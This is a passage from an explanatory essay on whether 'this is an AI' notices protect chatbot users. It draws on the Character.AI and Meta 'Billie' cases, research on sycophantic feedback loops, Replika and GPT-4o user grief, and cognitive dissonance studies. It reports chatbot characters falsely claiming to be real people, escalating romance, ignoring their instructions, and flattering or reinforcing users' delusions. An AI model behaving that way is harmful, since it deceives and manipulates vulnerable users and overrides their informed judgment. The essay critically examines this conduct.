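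- The failure-to-warn claim survived too. In Florida, someone who didn't read a warning label can't blame an injury on what the label left out. The founders objected that the complaint didn't show that Garcia routinely read warnings, and the court answered that she didn't need to allege a history of heeding them. The missing warning in this claim was one to her as a parent, and she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.
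- The judge was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. If other courts come to agree, states will find it easier to restrict what a character may claim about itself.

The court dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. It never mentioned the notice above the chat. At a trial, the company could have argued that no reasonable user would believe a character's claims when the notice labelled them as made up. Garcia's lawyers could have answered that a general notice doesn't excuse a specific lie. The parties settled, so no court has ruled on these arguments, and the allegations about Sewell remain unproven.

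NBC News reported in *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen's suicide* that Character.AI had announced a revised disclaimer reminding users that the AI is not a real person. The revision changed the subject from whether the words were true to who produces them. If Roose is right, the new disclaimer would have told Sewell something he already knew.

### Two deaths are a poor sample

These cases establish that people can come to harm with a notice on the screen, but not how often that happens. Both became public because somebody died and the family spoke out. A user who reads the label, finds the character less interesting and closes the app would not appear in news reports or court files. By October 2024 people had downloaded Character.AI more than 10 million times. To estimate how often its label fails, a researcher would need to know how many of those users formed a false belief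 or a harmful attachment, and how many would have done so without the label. The complaint reproduces app store reviews as evidence that characters had fooled many customers, but Garcia's lawyers picked the reviews, so they can't be used to estimate how many users were affected.

The cases also can't show whether a better label would have worked, because neither user saw one. Wongbandue might have been helped by a notice that stayed in view, the removal of the blue check mark, or a truthful answer to his question, but none of these was tried, so it's unclear which, if any, would have worked. A reminder every three hours, as in New York, would probably have made no difference, since the whole exchange was only about a thousand words.

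The disclosures may also have failed at different points in the two cases. Perhaps Wongbandue never noticed the label, didn't understand it, or believed Billie instead. By Roose's account, Sewell noticed and believed the message, but his feelings didn't change. A clearer notice might help in a case like Wongbandue's, but it is hard to see how it would help in one like Sewell's.

### Two messages on one screen

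In both cases, the company that runs the chatbot showed everybody the same short notice, which conflicted with what its character told the user. The character knew the user's name, was affectionate, and kept writing. It isn't surprising that the character had more influence than the notice, and the Wongbandue transcript suggests some reasons.

The notice appeared once, before the conversation had begun to matter to him, whereas Billie claimed to be real later, when he was wavering and asked her. The notice was fixed text and couldn't respond, so her claim went unanswered. The wording, "Messages are generated by AI", was also easy to misread, because a confused reader might suppose that a woman called Billie was using software to write the messages. Since both the notice and the character came from Meta, he had no obvious reason to trust one over the other. He plainly liked Billie, so motivated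 reasoning would have inclined him to believe her.

Users can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI and the character doesn't deny it. The Garcia complaint quotes a Google research paper on LaMDA, co-written by both founders of Character.AI, which acknowledges that people extend social expectations to systems that behave like humans "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". The founders had therefore put their names to this observation before Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. A character that denies being an AI adds to the problem by undermining users' awareness as well.

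A character that never leaves its role gives the same answer to "are you real?" whether the user is playing along or sincerely asking. This weakens the companies' best defence, which is that the chats are fiction and the disclaimer marks them as fiction, much as a theatre does for an actor who says he is a king. Many users surely understand Character.AI this way and would be annoyed by a Daenerys who kept breaking off to explain that she was a language model. But Wongbandue never asked for romantic role play, according to Horwitz. He also gave fairly clear signs of confusion, which a human actor would have noticed.

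The obvious remedy is to make the character admit that it is an AI. Some of the laws that followed New York's do this in part by barring chatbots from claiming to be human. But an admission is harder to guarantee than a banner, because instructions only make a reply more or less likely. A tester working for Garcia's side created a character on Character.AI with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone, and after a few exchanges she did. That was a short test of a 2024 model, run by one party to a lawsuit, and newer models follow instructions more reliably, but not perfectly. It is also unclear whether users would believe the admission more readily from the character than from the company.

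### The feedback model

The character's claims to be real compete with the notice that it is an AI. They also depend on what the user writes, so the user and the chatbot can reinforce each other's claims. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a model of how this might work. The title borrows a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

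The chatbot's part in the loop starts with its training. Companies tune chatbots partly on ratings from people, who tend to rate agreement highly, so chatbots learn to agree, a tendency known as sycophancy. Chatbots also adapt to what is already in the conversation. The user gives extra weight to information that fits what they already think, prefers comforting conclusions, and readily assumes that a fluent partner has a mind.

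Suppose a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot treats it as reasonable, in confident and sympathetic language. The user takes this as an independent opinion, becomes surer and puts the suspicion more strongly. The chatbot then responds to the stronger version, so its next reply goes further too. Dohnány and colleagues argue that the same loop can strengthen beliefs about the chatbot itself, such as the belief that it cares, and so deepen the attachment. Withdrawal from friends and relatives makes this worse, because they might have objected.

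To test the idea, the researchers simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played an office worker who hadn't been invited to a team lunch and wondered whether this was deliberate. The worker's initial level of paranoia varied. The other copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, ranging from inquisitive to openly reinforcing the paranoia. The researchers ran each combination of paranoia level and style ten times, for a total of 300 ten-turn conversations. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

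The researchers found that the paranoia rating of each side's message predicted the rating of the other side's next message, after allowing for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each side's own earlier level. The coefficient was 0.450 from worker to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to worker. A coefficient of zero would mean that one side's paranoia did not help predict the other's next message.

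This is decent evidence for the chatbot's half of the loop but very weak evidence for the human half, because no humans took part. A language model playing a worried employee has the same tendency to go along with its partner that the researchers attribute to chatbots, so a loop between two language models is roughly what one would expect. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking, and they call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

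The rest of the support Dohnány and colleagues offer is mixed. Two of them are clinicians who report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. They cite research in which the heaviest ChatGPT users were more likely to see it as a friend and also had worse psychological and social outcomes, but this could easily be because lonely and unwell people use it more. Another study they cite fits less well with an explanation based on attachment. In a general knowledge task, people's beliefs shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. If that holds more widely, a user could accept that the system is an AI with no inner life and be all the more persuaded by it. According to the paper's declaration of interests, one member of the team works at Microsoft AI and two at Google DeepMind, although the paper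 is unflattering to chatbot companies.

The model fits Sewell's case better than Wongbandue's. Sewell used the app for about ten months and wrote in his journal as though he and the character shared one mood, which such a loop might produce. The Wongbandue transcript is short, and Billie, not Wongbandue, kept escalating. He voiced doubt at least twice, and an agreeable chatbot might have accepted his suggestion to slow down. A persona designed to flirt is a simpler explanation for the escalation.

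If the feedback-loop model is right, a notice has limited power whatever its wording, because it can affect only the user's half of the loop. The app displays the banner, which is normally not part of the language model's input, so the chatbot goes on responding to a conversation in which nobody has mentioned that it is an AI. Dohnány and colleagues instead recommend teaching people to regard chatbots as systems that play roles, which is closer to the full explanation Weizenbaum had in mind than to a label. They didn't test that approach either, and their simulated conversations contained no disclosures.

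## Replika and GPT-4o users who knew and grieved anyway

According to Roose, Sewell Setzer knew that no human was typing and became attached anyway. One case can't show how common that is, but two product changes give a wider view. In each, a company altered or withdrew a chatbot that its users knew was software, and many of them reacted in public as if they had lost someone.

### Replika's filters, February 2023

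Replika advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares", so a new user has read something like an AI disclosure before the first chat. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said that most subscribers had a romantic relationship with their companion. Some of these relationships included erotic roleplay, which the company began to filter early in 2023. The blog post *replika your money or your wife* (March 2023) reports that Kuyda confirmed on 12 February that the filters "are here to stay" and called them necessary for safety. In March the company restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

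Some users concluded that their companion was no longer the same one, even though the app still opened and their accounts were intact. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of users who lost companions while China brought in new AI rules, describes this reaction in its review of earlier research.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied the Replika change in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They used the term "identity discontinuity" for users' perception that their companion had become a different one. Users who perceived this were more likely to mourn, and to value the "new" companion less than the "original". Experiments found the same pattern. In further studies, people who used AI companions reported feeling closer to the companion than to their best human friend, and they mourned its loss more than the loss of other products. The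 comparison with a best friend is weak evidence about people who don't use companion apps, because those who do may well have fewer close friends than most.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a case study of the episode by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues, who found that users saw the sudden removal as equivalent to their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company.

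An earlier episode suggests that these users missed more than the sex. In December 2020, a Replika update erased the history that companions had built up with their users. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), an analysis of what Replika users wrote on Reddit, reports that the community responded with grief rather than mere annoyance. Complaints about lost continuity were the smallest category in the analysis, with 866 records, in which the word "reset" appears 315 times. Users wrote of a "loss of progress", as they might about a relationship that had to start over.

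An update like this makes the companion's artificial nature harder to ignore than any notice could, because users see that a company can rewrite their partner overnight. If Bores is right about what a reminder does, the update should have weakened their attachment. The users who posted mourned, though others may have become less attached and left without posting. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the update also took away what users were attached to, whereas a reminder leaves the companion unchanged.

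### GPT-4o goes, comes back and goes again

ChatGPT is sold as an assistant, not a companion. GPT-4o, the model behind it from May 2024, was the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with no transition period. According to the company's release notes, quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Users who returned to a long GPT-4o chat therefore got replies from a different model in the same window. One student, whom Lai quotes from a press report, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

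Users protested immediately, and not only in English. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said the old model had been like a friend of the heart and added, "I cried all morning." In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, reported in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

Altman gave way within a day, writing on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it in their menu again. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he also said that some people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology.

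OpenAI had reasons to want users off GPT-4o. Days before the GPT-5 launch, it admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. To reduce dependence, OpenAI changed how the chatbot behaved. The grief over GPT-4o does not prove that the bonds were good for the people who had them.

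OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so the promised "plenty of notice" was fifteen days. OpenAI's *Model release notes* confirm that the model was removed on that date. Business and education customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, by Willison's figure, and 0.1 percent of that is 700,000 people. This estimate is rough because OpenAI didn't say which total the percentage referred to. If the total included free users, GPT-4o was more popular among those who could choose it than the percentage suggests, because the August reversal had restored it only to paying customers.

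### What the GPT-4o protesters wrote

Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o, which includes the model's version number. They could not have campaigned for GPT-4o without knowing that it was software with a successor, so every post took for granted the information in an AI disclosure.

Lai collected all 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers coded them by hand. About 27 percent expressed an emotional bond with the model, about 13 percent depended on it for work, and 6 percent did both. Some of the mourners knew that the model was an AI. One said farewell to "Hugh — my ChatGPT-4o, best AI friend and emotional support cryptid". Another wrote, "Rest in latent space, my love", using the technical name for the internal numerical representations that a model computes with.

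The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so the 27 percent is a share of posts, not people. The sample also includes only people upset enough to post. Lai also warns that users may exaggerate their grief for an audience.

Some of the anger had little to do with attachment. Lai found that 27.7 percent of posts mentioning a loss of choice also included demands for rights or fair treatment, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. But posts with explicit or coercive language about lost choice were not clearly more likely to mention grief or friendship. The size of the protest is therefore a poor measure of how many people were attached, since any company that takes away a tool people pay for can expect complaints.

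Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of the posts clear enough to sort, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason was trust or the continuity of a relationship (37 percent), followed by the model's style (31 percent) and users' rights (29 percent). A post could have two reasons. The relationship reason appeared in about one in seven of all the posts clear enough to sort.

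In Wu's timeline, posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, higher than at the first removal, even though users had had two weeks' warning and half a year to get used to the idea. Only 2 percent of posts were mainly about alternatives to switch to. Groups can sustain feelings as well as beliefs, and some of this persistence comes from the hashtag itself, which by then had become a movement with petitions and regulars who averaged about ten posts each.

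### Knowing and loving at once

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members whose name is itself an AI disclosure. They used language models to sort its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, and coping with model updates and loss was one of the six main themes. In one post, a user announces an engagement to a chatbot called Kasper after five months of dating. Kasper had described the sort of ring he would like to give, the user found several online and sent him photos, and he picked one. The user evidently understood that Kasper couldn't go to a shop and arranged the proposal accordingly.

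The forum's moderators forbid discussion of whether AI is sentient or conscious, because it "tends to derail what the community is about". So members can live with the contradiction partly by agreeing not to discuss it. The ban also makes it hard to tell from the forum how many members privately think their partner is conscious. The researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts, so their sample favors what the community liked best and may leave out many doubts and regrets.

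Other users consider the relationship real because of what it does for them. Lai quotes one who credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression and added, "he's not just LLM, code to me." The writer doesn't deny that GPT-4o is code, but says it is more than that to them.

Arelí Rocha, who read several years of discussions among Replika users, observed that the chatbots also feel more real because they pick up a user's slang, humour and even typos. *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, an article about her work from the Annenberg School for Communication, has a heading that treats the chatbot as both a partner and software: "Guiding Your Partner Through a System Update".

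How users grieve also depends on what they think the companion is made of. Jaime Banks studied people who had used Soulmate AI, a companion app that shut down. As Lai summarises her findings, some users thought of the companion as a character they could carry elsewhere and tried to recreate it on another service, while others thought it existed only in that app and mourned its death. Many GPT-4o users likewise thought their companion existed only in that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of their companion. This user knew that Rui depended on a particular model, so the model's retirement meant losing him. Someone with a vaguer idea of how ChatGPT works might have noticed a change after moving to GPT-5 but believed they were still talking to Rui.

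In a survey, Manoli and colleagues asked users to rank sixteen roles that a chatbot might play for them, with sixteen as the top score. Replika users gave "friend" 13.0 on average and "human" 9.7, so many of them had a friend whom they didn't particularly regard as human. They also reported far more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, by 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). The gap was half as large on whether the chatbot was a person.

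But the survey is also some evidence against the claim that attached users deny their companions an inner life. Of the Replika users, 27.7 percent thought that some existing AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9 percent of ChatGPT users. Replika users also rated their own chatbot as much more sentient than ChatGPT users rated theirs. The interviews, in which users denied the chatbot "real" human qualities, involved only 15 people from each group. It seems likely that most heavy users don't think their companion is conscious, but that a sizeable minority believe or half believe it is.

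### The argument that reminders are risky

Five days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published the commentary that warns against relying on reminders. Their argument starts from users like these. Some of its steps, as their universities report them, have much more evidence than others.

The studies above agree that attached users already know the chatbot is an AI, although they cover heavy users and people who post online. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also cites a survey of 827 companion users in which many acknowledged the risk of becoming dependent.

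Knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't prevent attachment, since many people in the data both knew and were attached. Knowing might still weaken attachment, but these data can't show whether it does. To find out, a researcher has to vary what people are told, as the labelling experiments do.

There is decent evidence that people confide in chatbots because the listener isn't human, though it comes mostly from what users say about themselves. In *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, a study of app descriptions and user reviews, one reviewer wrote that talking to an AI meant not "overburdening my friends or family". *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human-AI interaction, includes an experiment in which people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when its interface had a visual cue. This supports the claim only indirectly, and only if the cue made the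 chatbot seem more like a person. People are also not always right about why they confide. They may do so partly because the chatbot is free, patient and available at any hour.

Confiding deepens attachment, according to decades of research on self-disclosure that Campos-Castillo cites in an interview (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). The evidence for chatbots is thinner. Wu describes a study by Marita Skjuve and colleagues that followed 25 people and their chatbots for twelve weeks. Relationships generally developed gradually through continued interaction, much as a standard theory of human closeness predicts, but users differed widely in how much they disclosed. Because the study had no comparison group that was kept from confiding, it can't show whether confiding causes closeness or closeness leads people to confide.

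**So a reminder could increase attachment.** This is an inference from the previous two steps, and it also assumes that a reminder would prompt users to confide more by bringing the chatbot's non-human nature to mind. Nobody in these studies received a reminder. According to WUWM, a Milwaukee public radio station, the two researchers also see a privacy risk, since users may share intimate details without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or a lawyer.

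**A reminder could sadden an isolated person.** Research that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite on drawing comfort from chatbots documents this sadness. The claim that a reminder causes or worsens it is an inference, though not a far-fetched one, since many people would rather not hear a painful truth again when they are low. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect the harm to depend on the subject of the conversation, and they want researchers to find out when operators should pause reminders. Article 47 lets operators choose the wording of a reminder but does not permit them to delay it.

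**In the worst case, a reminder could encourage a wish to join the companion.** This is the most serious step in the argument and has the least evidence. Campos-Castillo relies on one young person's final message and on press coverage of two teenagers who had both written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community that tries to move into alternate realities. She acknowledges that nobody knows whether interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether some other distress led to both. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a safety test in which researchers posed as a girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", but the researchers made up that line, so it is not evidence that reminders cause the wish. Because the harm is so grave, even a small probability of it is a good reason to test wordings before requiring them.

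In every branch of the argument, the step without data is the one involving the reminder. The branches are also hard to reconcile. If users are already firmly aware that the chatbot is an AI, a reminder adds nothing and shouldn't make them confide more or feel lonelier. Those harms can occur only if the knowledge had faded and the reminder brings it back. Bores relies on the same mechanism but expects the returning knowledge to weaken the attachment, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect it to hurt the user or make them confide more. Different accounts could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times.

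The reminder's wording also matters. Campos-Castillo's worry about sadness applies most strongly to the dropped sentence about human emotion, which she describes in the interview as part of New York's reminder. That sentence amounts to telling a lonely person that nobody cares about them back. The wording New York does require is milder and closer to something the user agreed with on the first day.

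### The users who may have left

Defenders of disclosure can fairly reply that the evidence about attached users comes only from people who stayed. Manoli and colleagues recruited only heavy users, Pataranutaporn and colleagues read the most popular posts on a forum for people with AI partners, and the GPT-4o studies started with people angry enough to use a hashtag. None of these studies includes people who opened a companion app, read that it was an AI, and deleted it because they saw no point in continuing. We can therefore learn little from these users about whether knowing prevents attachment.

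Suppose 200 people would become attached to a companion app if it didn't disclose that it is an AI. If a disclosure keeps half of them from becoming attached, a researcher who later surveys the attached users will find 100 people, all of whom know it is an AI and love it anyway. If the disclosure deters nobody, the researcher will find 200 such people. The interviews would read the same in both cases, even though the disclosure halved the number of attached users in the first.

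This reply is a much better defense of a notice at the start than of a periodic reminder, because the people still talking when New York's second notice comes due are the ones the first didn't put off. The surveys and forums are therefore quite a good sample of the people a three-hour reminder would reach, even if they may be a distorted sample of everyone who has tried a chatbot.

Even for the opening notice, the reply depends on people deciding early whether to have a relationship with an AI, and often they don't. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that relationships on the forum tended to grow unintentionally out of practical use. Someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a cover letter wants an AI, and has no attachment yet for the notice to discourage.

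## The 1954 flying-saucer group and the theory of dissonance

The Replika and GPT-4o users stayed attached while accepting that the chatbot was software. Contradicting people might even strengthen their beliefs, in which case a clear reminder might do more harm than a vague one. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from a small group near Chicago that expected a great flood on 21 December 1954.

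*When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) describes Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. The book doesn't use her real name. The messages told her that a flood would devastate North America and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her main followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, who were social psychologists, learned of the prediction from a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

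To prepare for the journey, the believers removed all metal from their clothes, practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and carried a stamped envelope as a passport. Several times Martin told them to rush outside to meet a saucer, but none came. Early on the 21st she wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. The authors' main evidence was the group's behaviour afterwards. It had been turning away most reporters, but now it contacted the press itself and announced that it would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping that the aliens would come a few days late.

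The authors had predicted something like this. The book's opening pages, which the blog post *A man with a conviction is a hard man to change* (2016) reproduces, set out five conditions under which they expected believers to recruit harder after events had proved them wrong:

1. The person holds the belief deeply, and it affects what they do.
2. The person has committed to it by taking an important action that is hard to undo.
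3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it.
4. Undeniable evidence against it arrives, and the person recognises it.
5. The person has the support of other believers.

The first two conditions make the belief hard to give up, while the third and fourth put pressure on the person to give it up. The fifth, support from other believers, decides the outcome. The authors thought that a lone believer would probably give up the belief, but that members of a group could help each other keep it and would try to win converts, since each new believer makes the belief look more plausible. Charles Laughead seemed to meet every condition. Shortly before the flood was due, he lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

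### What the archive shows

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers and with 1950s flying-saucer magazines. He concludes that the group recruited before the prophecy failed and stopped soon afterwards, and that the researchers helped produce the events they reported.

For the theory to pass its test, recruiting had to be rare before the failure and common after it. The book reports that in August 1954 Laughead sent an announcement, which also promised a book of Martin's teachings, to more than fifty editors and publishers, and that apparently none of them printed it. Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. In the spring, Martin's aliens had already told her to "spread the news, tell the story", and she mailed their messages to anyone who seemed interested.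 She told the observers that local police and parent-teacher groups objected to her work with young people.

Kelly also shows that the book treats similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the group's new zeal.

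Some of Kelly's evidence for early recruiting is weaker than it looks. Riecken's note about "a great deal of proselytizing" dates from 18 December, after the saucers had already failed to arrive once, so it could also support dissonance theory. But this objection doesn't apply to the letters, magazine articles and mailings from April to October.

The interference is harder to excuse. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favourite son of God. After the saucers failed to come, Riecken pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, called Martin's first attempt at an explanation "pretty dense" and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered in a long speech that he had burned every bridge and couldn't afford to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts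 were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the message that God had spared the world.

Other observers encouraged the group too. Elizabeth Williams claimed to have dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and she faked messages from extraterrestrials for one of the members. Martin took the arrival of Williams and a colleague as independent confirmation of her teachings. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* puts the authors and their observers at a third of the group. Members of such a group might well keep believing for a few days simply because so many people around them seemed to believe.

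Riecken prompted Laughead's speech, but he presumably didn't invent Laughead's feeling that he had given up too much, including his job and reputation, to be wrong. In it, Laughead describes the second condition in his own words. But it is only one man's account of himself on a very bad night, given to someone who had just begged him for reassurance.

The group fell apart soon afterwards. Marsh Ray, an observer who arrived on Christmas Day, saw no leadership and no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She later taught for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and her followers published 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly found nothing in them defending the flood prophecy or the message that explained away its failure.

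The authors' accounts also differ. In the 1956 book, 33 people attended the meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, where the Laugheads lived, and only eight of them were heavily committed. A year later Festinger wrote that the whole group of 25 to 30 had "believed completely". Kelly concludes that the authors misled their readers on purpose. He makes a strong case that they left out their own interference, which they had recorded in detail. He is less able to show what they privately believed about the theory, and he admits that the record doesn't show this.

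### What Martin kept

Kelly's evidence doesn't fully support his claim that Martin recanted. She told the magazine that she had never expected a physical rescue, but she didn't say that her messages were false. Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Both statements reinterpret the prophecy so that it no longer failed, roughly as dissonance theory would predict. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads ever recanted, and they later studied alien messages with Martin in Latin America.

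Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, defends the original study mainly by arguing that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. He told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general after the prophecy failed. Kelly anticipated this objection, noting that when *When Prophecy Fails* discussed earlier sects whose prophecies failed, it counted only each sect's own specific claim as refuted. By that standard, a continuing belief in aliens proves nothing. Kelly is right about what the 1956 hypothesis said, but Gulyas's point matters more for companion chatbots because it suggests that people can drop a specific claim and keep the outlook that made it attractive.

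*When Prophecy Fails* explains the collapse differently. Martin fled Chicago under threat of committal to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep custody of their children. According to the book, the group might have kept growing without these troubles. Nobody can rule this out. But before Kelly's paper, the blogger Neuroskeptic noted in Discover magazine that there was little sign that anyone except Martin believed for more than a few days. So the case offers at most a few days of renewed conviction in a group full of researchers, which is very little support for a general law.

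### Other failed prophecies

Later researchers looked for the same pattern and mostly didn't find it. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported a failure to replicate it in a Pentecostal group whose predicted catastrophe hadn't come. The group showed no burst of recruiting. Kelly lists several more cases. A Baha'i group lost members, conviction and enthusiasm when the apocalypse it had predicted didn't come. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have made several such predictions, found that they recruited less after a prediction failed.

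Scholars of religion nevertheless came to accept a milder claim, that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. J. Gordon Melton wrote in an influential 1985 review that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails". Survival is plausible partly because few groups are built around a single prediction, so when one fails, members still have the rest of their faith and one another.

Kelly disputes even this milder claim in a separate survey, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025). He argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, since a group that still exists is much easier to study than one that dissolved. Surveys of attached chatbot users have the same problem. Even among the published cases, he finds that the most common outcome is that the group ends. Two of Melton's five examples of survival had disintegrated at once, and a third had lost many members. Groups did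 better when their prophecy came from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when it came from a leader's private revelations.

A group's breakup doesn't prove that its members changed their minds, since they can go on believing privately. Still, on this evidence, a clear and public disproof usually weakens a movement and seems only rarely to strengthen one.

### The theory without the saucers

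Festinger published *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* in 1957, and most of the evidence for the theory comes from laboratory studies. It holds that people feel discomfort when they hold two inconsistent beliefs or act against a belief, and that they try to relieve it. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Cooper (2019) traces part of the idea to Festinger's earlier work on how people compare themselves with others. Festinger had already proposed there that people change their attitudes to satisfy a drive as well as in response to arguments.

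In the classic experiment, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a dull task had been enjoyable. Students paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty. The usual explanation is that twenty dollars is a good enough reason to lie and one dollar is not, so the students paid one dollar reduced the conflict between what they thought and what they had said by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

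Later researchers varied how much choice students had, instead of how much they were paid. They asked students to write in favour of something they opposed, and either reminded them that they were free to refuse or just told them to begin. According to the theory, the students who felt free should change their opinion more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

This version of the experiment failed its largest test. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modelled the study on a 1983 experiment that had reported a very large effect with ten people in each condition. Most students argued for higher tuition fees at their own university, while a comparison group suggested other topics for the university to look into.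 The researchers analysed 3,822 people after excluding students who had guessed the purpose, among others.

| What students did | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the unpopular policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
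| Wrote about other topics after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but made no difference to their opinions. The gap between the first two groups was 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Arguing for the policy shifted opinion by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with writing about something else. The students who argued for it also felt more conflicted, as the theory predicts. But among those reminded of their freedom, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, so the discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

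Defenders of the theory argue that the students who were simply told to write may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance, since their average rating of 4.44 for freedom to decline is close to the middle of the scale. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of their instructions. Students who had argued for the policy moved towards it only if they felt they had a choice.

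In reply, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, note that this analysis was exploratory and that the link could have another cause. For example, students with very strong opinions might both feel less free when writing against them and be less likely to change their minds. Sleegers and colleagues add that some older experiments reported the effect even though their instructed students rated their freedom even higher. Most of the older experiments had fewer than 25 people in each condition, so their results are much less reliable than the new one.

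Sleegers and colleagues tested only one kind of experiment, so they don't claim to have disproved the theory. They worry more generally that it is hard to refute. If people don't change their attitude, a defender of the theory can say that they relieved the discomfort by deciding the matter was trivial, or attributed the discomfort to something else.

The small shift that did replicate may matter for companion users. Someone who knows that the chatbot is software but writes to it every evening as if it missed them is expressing a view they don't hold, a little like the students. The students' opinions moved after no more than five minutes of typing, even when they had only followed instructions. A user who writes for hours might shift further, and a one-line notice would then have to outweigh the user's own words as well as the chatbot's. This is speculation, because the students were arguing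 about tuition fees and the researchers measured their opinions immediately afterwards.

### The five conditions and a chatbot notice

Suppose one user has never thought their companion was human and loves it anyway, while another accepts that it is software but is convinced it is conscious. Both receive a notice that the companion is an AI. The table applies the five conditions published in 1956 to each case.

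| Condition | Knows it is software and loves it | Convinced that it is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief that affects behaviour | Doesn't hold the belief that the notice denies | Often holds |
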